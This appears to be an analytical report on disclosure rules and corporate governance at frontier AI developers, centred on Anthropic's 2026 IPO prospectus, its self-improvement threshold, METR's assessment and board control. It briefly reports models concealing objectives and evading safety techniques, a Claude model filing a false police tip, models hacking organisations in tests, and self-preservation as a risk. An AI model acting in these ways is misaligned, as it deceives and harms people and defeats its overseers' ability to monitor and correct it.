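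The US government has relied on companies' promises. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI is the only private company of the six. The auditors could examine what a financial auditor ignores, but their value to the public will depend on how much access they get and whether they publish their findings.

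| Rules | Do they bind private developers? | What they add | Who sees it | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US securities reporting | Only above the shareholder limits | Accounts, major contracts, executive pay, investment risks | The public | In force; lighter rules proposed in 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Safety frameworks, model reports, risks from internal use, safety incidents | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the state sees the rest | In force since 1 January 2026 |
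| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | The public and the state | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Technical documents, systemic risks, serious incidents, a summary of training data | Mainly the EU's AI Office; the data summary is public | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if they sign | Detailed safety frameworks and model reports | Mainly the AI Office | Published in July 2025 |
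| US voluntary commitments | Yes, if they join | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not yet clear | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The penalties are small compared with these companies' revenue, except in Europe. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion.

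### Protection for whistleblowers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives staff at listed companies a protection that staff at private companies mostly lack. It bars a listed company from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules, even if they tell only their manager. An employee fired for such a report can seek reinstatement and back pay.

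The Act covers a warning that a model is dangerous only if the warning also concerns fraud or a breach of those rules, so it can cover more safety complaints when a company tells investors more about safety. Suppose a listed developer writes in its annual report that it tests every model for signs of deception before using it in research. An engineer who reports that the company skipped the tests is probably protected, because investors may have been misled. The engineer's claim would be much weaker if the company had said nothing about testing.

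Employees who go to the SEC also have some protection at private companies, which can break securities law when they sell shares to investors or staff. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, and gives them 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC also forbids agreements that discourage people from contacting it. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements.

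SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk, at both listed and private developers. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety without showing that anyone misled investors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But these protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the same danger would have to rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for employees who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous training run may not be illegal.

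## What did Anthropic's listing reveal about self-improvement?

Anthropic's most important disclosure about self-improvement was its statement that AI had dramatically accelerated progress, meeting the threshold in the company's own safety policy. It added this statement to its prospectus in an amendment on 10 November 2026, the day it began pitching its shares to investors. Outsiders still can't see most of the evidence for it. They already knew most of the other things the prospectus says about AI doing research.

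### AI research in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors that its models write more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If those models are misaligned, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, they could undermine the safety work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". So one generation of AI could pass a fault to the next while people became less able to detect it.

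Mowshowitz paraphrases Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company as expecting to lose to its rivals without it. But *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a warning that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

### Catastrophic risk and past failures

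The prospectus's best-known passage is about human extinction. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't take appropriate precautions. Harmful behaviour could come from misalignment, badly specified objectives or a system trying to preserve itself. Nolan also reports a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

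Some of the listing's warnings describe current risks. Anthropic's most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. The company calls its safeguards "incomplete" and admits that people have bypassed them. Huxiu counts nine risk factors about safety, six of which concern AI itself, including recursive self-improvement.

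Investors who followed the news would already have known that the warnings about autonomous behaviour weren't hypothetical. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police in a homicide investigation, and the incident became public earlier in October. ABC News' report on the prospectus also links to an earlier story about Anthropic's models hacking three organisations on their own during tests.

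### What Anthropic's threshold measures

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models become more capable. Anthropic calls it "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo. A single model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, was close to that.

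Anthropic can also meet the threshold if its models start to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

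The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier. In a hypothetical example, an improvement takes six months of staff work and four months of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff twice as productive, the improvement takes seven months instead of ten, so progress is only 1.4 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to make the staff six times as productive.

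Anthropic's policy lets it count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. It based the November determination on its overall pace of progress and the performance it expected of future models, not on its observations of current ones. Allowing this is reasonable because a new model's test scores reflect research from months earlier, so a company that waited for the scores would take its precautions too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast by testing a released model. As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

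Meeting the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to watching its research more closely. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", it would record critical AI development work and use AI to search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

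### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, and most of the change came in the two weeks after it first published its prospectus.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | AI was speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | S-1 | No current model designated as exceeding the threshold; Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
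| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

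The last two statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the amendment covers the company's overall progress.

The public version of the August report was less complete than the private one. It described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2", which a reader could easily take to mean 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that read both versions, calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

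METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The public report therefore understated how close the judgement was, but it didn't hide a clear breach.

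The amendment of 2 November shows why changes in a risk factor can matter more than its original wording. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not" identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, which any company might say about a fast-moving technology. A week later it added that this had already happened. This disclosure shows that the company's ability to monitor its own research is limited, which makes the policy's use of forecasts look more sensible.

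### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence than the prospectus contains. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

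METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times. The result may not apply to work with less clear goals, such as choosing what to research.

Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The difference may arise because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up,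 or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This simple calculation leaves out a lot of uncertainty, but it suggests why a headline figure near 2 isn't enough to establish whether the company has met a threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

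METR's staff haven't all read the evidence the same way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as writing that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. She was writing in November, though, while the researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation in July.

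Mowshowitz also points out that public models alone don't clearly show the acceleration. They are consistent with a steady pace apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The speed-up became much clearer once METR added unreleased models, so an outsider with every public test score could still have missed it.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The removed material included forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

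Anthropic said it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, since a method that speeds up one developer could speed up the rest, but a company protecting its commercial lead could give the same reason. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the material, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway.

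The redacted forecasts matter because Anthropic based its November determination partly on what it expected from future models. Investors could read the conclusion but not enough of the evidence to judge it. The published statement is consistent with Anthropic expecting a threefold acceleration by summer or only a doubling by the end of 2027, and investors would value the shares very differently depending on which they thought it expected.

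The redactions also weaken the argument that a developer must stay private to keep its research secret, because Anthropic went public without giving its rivals the evidence it considered most useful to them. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for more of this evidence, which lawmakers might then be able to read without publishing.

### What was new

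Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was taking over much of its research work. In May, Jack Clark put the odds of an autonomous loop by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic's engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

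Anthropic also faced outside scrutiny before the IPO. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which became the central question in November.

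Some of the prospectus's warnings leaked about a month before the public filing, though the leak was still a result of the IPO. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* covered them in September, after Reuters had seen a draft.

Two statements about acceleration seem to have been new: that Anthropic had once failed to notice an acceleration in time, and that it had now met its threshold. Zinner searched Anthropic's newsroom and policy page for a separate announcement that the threshold had been met and found none. Someone who followed the company's safety publications but not its securities filings could have missed this.

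The accounts added some indirect evidence. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. AI doing more of the work would raise that figure, but so would a surge in customers, which Anthropic certainly had. The same article reports that computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160% of revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026. That drop is better evidence of sales growth than of how much research AI does.

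### Would Anthropic have said it anyway?

Without an IPO, Anthropic would probably still have made a similar statement under its safety policy, but later. In its system card of 9 November, it promised to say more "soon" about trends in acceleration. It published its two previous risk reports in February and August, so at the same interval the next would be due in February 2027. On that timetable, the IPO brought the announcement forward by up to three months, which is a long time if progress really is twice as fast as before.

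The IPO may also have led Anthropic to state more clearly whether it had met the threshold. In August, when no investor was relying on the wording, Anthropic wrote "less than a factor of 2" about an estimate close to 2. In October, it told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. That could have remained literally true for months, but it could have misled prospective investors once METR had published its assessment and Anthropic itself expected a doubling. On 10 November, Anthropic replaced the sentence with a statement that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) amended the prospectus again on 17 November, the day before the company set the share price.

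This explanation is an inference from the timing. Anthropic might have made its decision that week because new research results had come in, or equally because of METR's assessment. The assessment would probably have appeared without an IPO, since METR was already reviewing Anthropic's work before the company announced its draft S-1.

Securities law also applied here to something unusually specific, a threshold that Anthropic had defined and published. Investors could therefore reasonably expect to know whether the company had met it. A developer with no such threshold could go public and say only that AI "may" accelerate its research. The listing gave Anthropic a reason to disclose promptly, but the threshold itself came from its voluntary policy.

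### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complains that in its listing Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

Many reporters had the opposite reaction. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors the "wildest" in the history of IPOs. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But length is a poor measure of frankness. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, notes that companies commonly list many risks.

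The wording of the extinction passage supports Mowshowitz. It reports that "concerns have been raised" without stating whether the company's leaders share them, and it gives no probability. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. If investors took even the lower figure seriously, that risk would matter more than anything else in the document.

Mowshowitz's criticism is less convincing on self-improvement. Anthropic is evasive in the filing about how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, but it is fairly frank about how it could lose control of its research. It told investors that its models increasingly do its safety research, that the models have learned to evade some safety techniques, and that the company had missed an acceleration before. These specific admissions could put off buyers.

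### Comparison with OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI published a comparable amount about the automation of its research while it was a private company. Its September figures on what its agents could do and how often people had to step in describe daily research work better than the quoted parts of Anthropic's prospectus do. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, which matters more for judging whether a takeoff has begun.

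The comparison suggests that private developers will publish a lot about self-improvement when they choose to. Anthropic's figures on code, published in June, were also voluntary. The IPO also obliged Anthropic to correct the record when circumstances changed, whereas OpenAI can decide for itself when to publish an update. OpenAI's confidential draft S-1 presumably contains risk factors about AI research too, but the public will see them only if the company goes ahead with an IPO.

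Companies can disclose very different amounts about risk under the same rules. Risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Ortutay, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. SpaceX's 38 pages also covered rockets as well as AI. Such a large difference suggests that a listing alone doesn't determine how much a developer tells investors about the risks of its AI, although a short section could still contain sharper warnings than a long one.

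## Who controls the leading AI companies, and to whom do their boards answer?

Outside shareholders can't replace the board at any of the five main US developers of frontier AI. Bodies set up to protect a public mission choose most or all of the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and founders hold most of the votes at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. Anthropic's IPO moved some power from investors to founders.

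### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic told investors that it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, including three board seats, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
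| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

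Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither has general voting rights. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares sold will generally convert to Class A shares and gain votes. This would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not those of the founders, whose Class F shares carry 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares exist.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, they own a little over 9% of the company through these shares. About a third of Anthropic's stock is in non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund, so the founders have nearly 14% of the Class A votes. If they cast those votes the same way as their Class F votes, which make up 50.1%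 of the general vote, they control about 57% of it. The portion above 50.1% will shrink as they give shares away.

Each of them holds a small stake. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) put Dario Amodei's at about 2% in August, and 240 million shares come to about 1.3% of the company after the IPO.

### How Anthropic's founders fill three seats

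The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and Class F shares carry enough votes to decide the result alone. A majority of the founders decides how to vote those shares. Four founders who agree can therefore fill all three seats while owning about 5% of the company.

If the founders can't reach a majority, Class F votes split in the same proportions as Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Suppose three founders back one candidate, three back another and the seventh abstains. If the first candidate gets 70% of the Class A votes, that candidate also gets 70% of the Class F votes and wins. Public investors could decide an election mainly when the founders are divided in this way.

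The founders' 50.1% of the votes has no expiry date, but it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven as members of the company that holds Class F. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that each founder must also keep some shares, but Lichtenberg writes that they could give away 98% and still have a say. At the extreme, two of three remaining founders could together control half the votes with about 10 million shares, or 0.05% of the company.

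Even after Class F lapses, public shareholders would gain power slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors would face election each year. The trust would still choose four of the seven directors.

### How the trust fills the other four

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four directors through its Class T share, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

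In October the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety research, which fits Mowshowitz's view that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

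The trustees may also not be independent of the founders. The founders helped select the first trustees, and every later trustee has joined through that group. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

The trust has also been slow to use its main power. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust has a board majority only when it fills all its seats, and the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so his side would have won a tied vote.

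Even then, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so if they thought a model was too dangerous, they would mostly have to work through the directors. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes one exception. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' AI makes the danger unavoidable anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. That could matter a lot in a race towards recursive self-improvement, where a company could readily justify continuing by arguing that its rivals will do so regardless.

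### Overruling the trust

For three years, outsiders couldn't tell how easily stockholders could overrule the trust. Its legal designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but they didn't give the percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

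The charter didn't settle the matter either. As loops pointed out before the IPO, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any way of overriding the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before the IPO") still described a trust that could block major decisions and whose terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 four days later.

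Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. The founders can't do so alone, and neither can outside investors. The employees' votes come from Class E, which Business Standard described in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

How much protection this gives depends on whether staff would side with the trustees against the founders. In the only comparable case, staff sided with the chief executive against the board. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's staff may care more about the trust's purpose, but many of them also own shares, and they know the founders much better than they know trustees such as Ben Bernanke.

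Public shareholders can do little to defend the trust in court. Sharma reports that an outside investor or group can enforce the trust agreement only if it has held 10% of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and keeps them throughout the case. That stake is roughly as many shares as Anthropic sold in its IPO, and was worth around $90 billion at the IPO price. The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement on their own.

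### OpenAI's foundation and its promises to two states

OpenAI's formal structure is simpler. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Stokel-Walker gives the foundation's stake as 26%, which was its size after the October 2025 restructuring. The $122 billion funding round since then has probably diluted it. The foundation controls the board through special voting rights, so the size of its stake doesn't affect its control.

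The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. The most important one for a takeoff is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors have no such rule and must weigh profit against safety even when a model might be dangerous.

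OpenAI also agreed that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require changes to safety measures, and could even halt a release that met the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no equally direct power. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates still normally makes these decisions on advice from an internal safety group, so the committee has to choose to step in.

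Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for them to challenge the company's decisions. The conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, the chair, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI safety researcher and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, and he can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

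Two independent directors can't outvote the other directors, but public officials can enforce these promises, which would still bind OpenAI after an IPO. OpenAI's foundation therefore answers partly to elected officials. Anthropic has made no equivalent agreement with a state, so its trustees answer mainly to one another.

### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and with it xAI, through shares with extra votes. Before the two companies merged, he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, though the merger and the IPO have changed those figures. xAI dropped its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, so its directors have no separate public benefit to weigh against profit.

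Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 with about 13% of its shares, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each. The share terms may have changed since then. According to a headline displayed beside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Zuckerberg told directors he might leave California to avoid a wealth tax, and Meta responded with a new class of stock.

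Alphabet also has ten-vote Class B shares, which aren't publicly traded, along with ordinary Class A shares and non-voting Class C shares. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had a little over half the votes between them in 2025, so they control the company only if they agree. Together, they could replace its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

These companies have no counterpart to Anthropic's trust. If Zuckerberg or Musk wanted to speed up automated research and the directors objected, he could use his votes to replace them.

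### What directors owe

Directors owe the same basic duties no matter who elected them. In Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet are incorporated, directors must inform themselves before deciding and act in good faith for the company. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it, even if it turns out badly.

Directors of a public benefit corporation are also bound by its balancing duty, but the test is lenient. They satisfy it if they are informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve the decision. Suppose Anthropic's board must choose between releasing a model now and a six-month delay that would cost shareholders $70 billion. The board could probably defend either choice, because the law allows directors to be careful but doesn't require it.

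The duty to oversee central risks may be more demanding. It comes from *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The court reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about serious problems reaches them. They can breach this duty by setting up no reporting system, or by deliberately ignoring the warnings from one they have.

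*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how the duty applies to a danger central to a company's business. In 2015, a listeria outbreak traced to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Managers had received warnings for years, but nothing required them to tell the board, which had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had reported to the board on operations generally. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough for a risk it called "mission critical", and let the shareholder's case continue.

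An AI developer's board would struggle to argue that losing control of a model is a less central risk to its business than listeria is to an ice cream maker's. Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. At OpenAI, the committee belongs to the company's foundation. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, propose in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that corporate law should require every AI startup to have such a committee.

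Having a committee may satisfy the oversight duty without making anyone safer. If its members read a report that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and approve the release anyway, they have still overseen the risk. Delaware courts also apply *Caremark* much more readily to lawbreaking than to dangerous but legal business decisions. California's SB 53 may therefore strengthen the duty, because directors who never ask whether the company has made its required risk assessments are ignoring a legal obligation.

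Faster research makes oversight harder. A committee that meets every three months might have been adequate when models improved slowly, but if the pace doubled, each meeting would have to cover what used to be six months of progress. When Anthropic failed to notice an acceleration in time, its directors are unlikely to have learned of it before its managers did.

### Rules a controlled company can skip

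Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors must also set executives' pay and choose or recommend board candidates. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements, because whoever controls it can elect the board regardless of what a nominating committee recommends.

Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL. It uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the nominations and governance committee. Through that committee, she also gets advance notice of new trustees, although the trustees decide whom to appoint.

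Even with the exemption, a controlled company must have an independent audit committee. Its founders may choose to keep other committees independent too, but no exchange rule prevents them from reversing that choice.

### What ordinary shareholders can still do

Class A holders can vote at Anthropic's annual meeting, but Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". A director the founders supported would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. A large protest vote could embarrass the board, and directors who care about their reputations might take notice.

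Shareholder proposals have the same limitation. At Meta, most outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for equal voting rights, and Zuckerberg's votes have defeated them every time. SpaceX's shareholders may struggle even to submit a proposal, because Texas law lets a listed company restrict proposals to shareholders with at least $1 million of its shares or 3% of its votes.

Asking for records is more promising. Delaware law lets shareholders, however small their holding, inspect certain company documents for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The shareholder in *Marchand* used this right to get the minutes showing that Blue Bell's board hardly discussed food safety. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, so shareholders now mainly get formal records, such as minutes and the papers directors received, and have a much harder time getting emails. An Anthropic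 shareholder who wanted to know whether the directors had discussed the November acceleration finding could ask for the minutes, but would need a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing and might have to keep the minutes confidential.

Shareholders of private Delaware companies have this right too, unless they have signed it away. A listing lets almost anyone become a shareholder. A safety campaigner can buy one share of Anthropic, but has no practical way to buy one of OpenAI.

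Finally, shareholders can sell, and Anthropic has good reason to care about its share price. But sellers can't control how the company interprets a fall, since the price drops just as much whether they sell because they think it is too reckless or too cautious. Index funds, which will probably become some of its largest holders, can't sell over governance without departing from their index.

### Does listing make a board accountable?

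Whom the boards answer to depends on whether accountability means having to explain decisions or being at risk of removal. Listing made Anthropic's board explain more. The public got to see the trust agreement, the voting terms and the names of the directors on each committee. By contrast, Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that at OpenAI "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed".

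Anthropic's IPO reduced outside investors' power over its board. Before it, the preferred shareholders, who had bought stock in the company's private funding rounds, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. If the company issued certain kinds of new stock without that director's approval, protections against dilution took effect. Now the founders' votes decide all three seats that the trust doesn't fill. A few large private investors could bargain for a seat, but millions of small public investors had to accept the terms in the prospectus or not buy.

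So listing makes the board of a company like this at most partly accountable. Executives may still behave better if they know that investors and journalists will read what the company publishes, but those readers can't replace directors they think are doing a bad job.

### Should anyone be able to remove the founders?

Anthropic justifies its structure by arguing that some decisions will have consequences far beyond the company. It writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the incentives to balance profit and public benefit when making those decisions. Most investors in a $1.5 trillion AI company presumably want it to grow quickly. If they could replace the board, a chief executive who stopped a valuable training run might be fired before anyone learned whether stopping had been right.

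Investors don't seem to suffer much from founder control, at least in the first few years. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs, showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over the three years after they listed, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually good companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so this doesn't show that the votes caused the returns. Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation, but if any did, strong demand from others more than made up for it.

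The main objection is that founders may become bad at the job, or change their goals, while nobody can remove them. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued this in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They pointed out that a founder's special skills matter less as an industry changes, and that founders who sell most of their shares bear little of the cost of their own mistakes. They proposed that extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders renew them. Anthropic's industry might change more in two years than most do in twenty, but its extra votes have no such limit.

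A founder with a small stake loses less by wasting shareholders' money, but also loses less by putting safety first, which matters at a company that may need to pause. In the $70 billion pause described earlier, a founder with 240 million shares would lose about $930 million, but less than $190 million after giving away 80% of them. Whether the founder wastes money or puts safety first depends on his or her character, which the structure can't guarantee.

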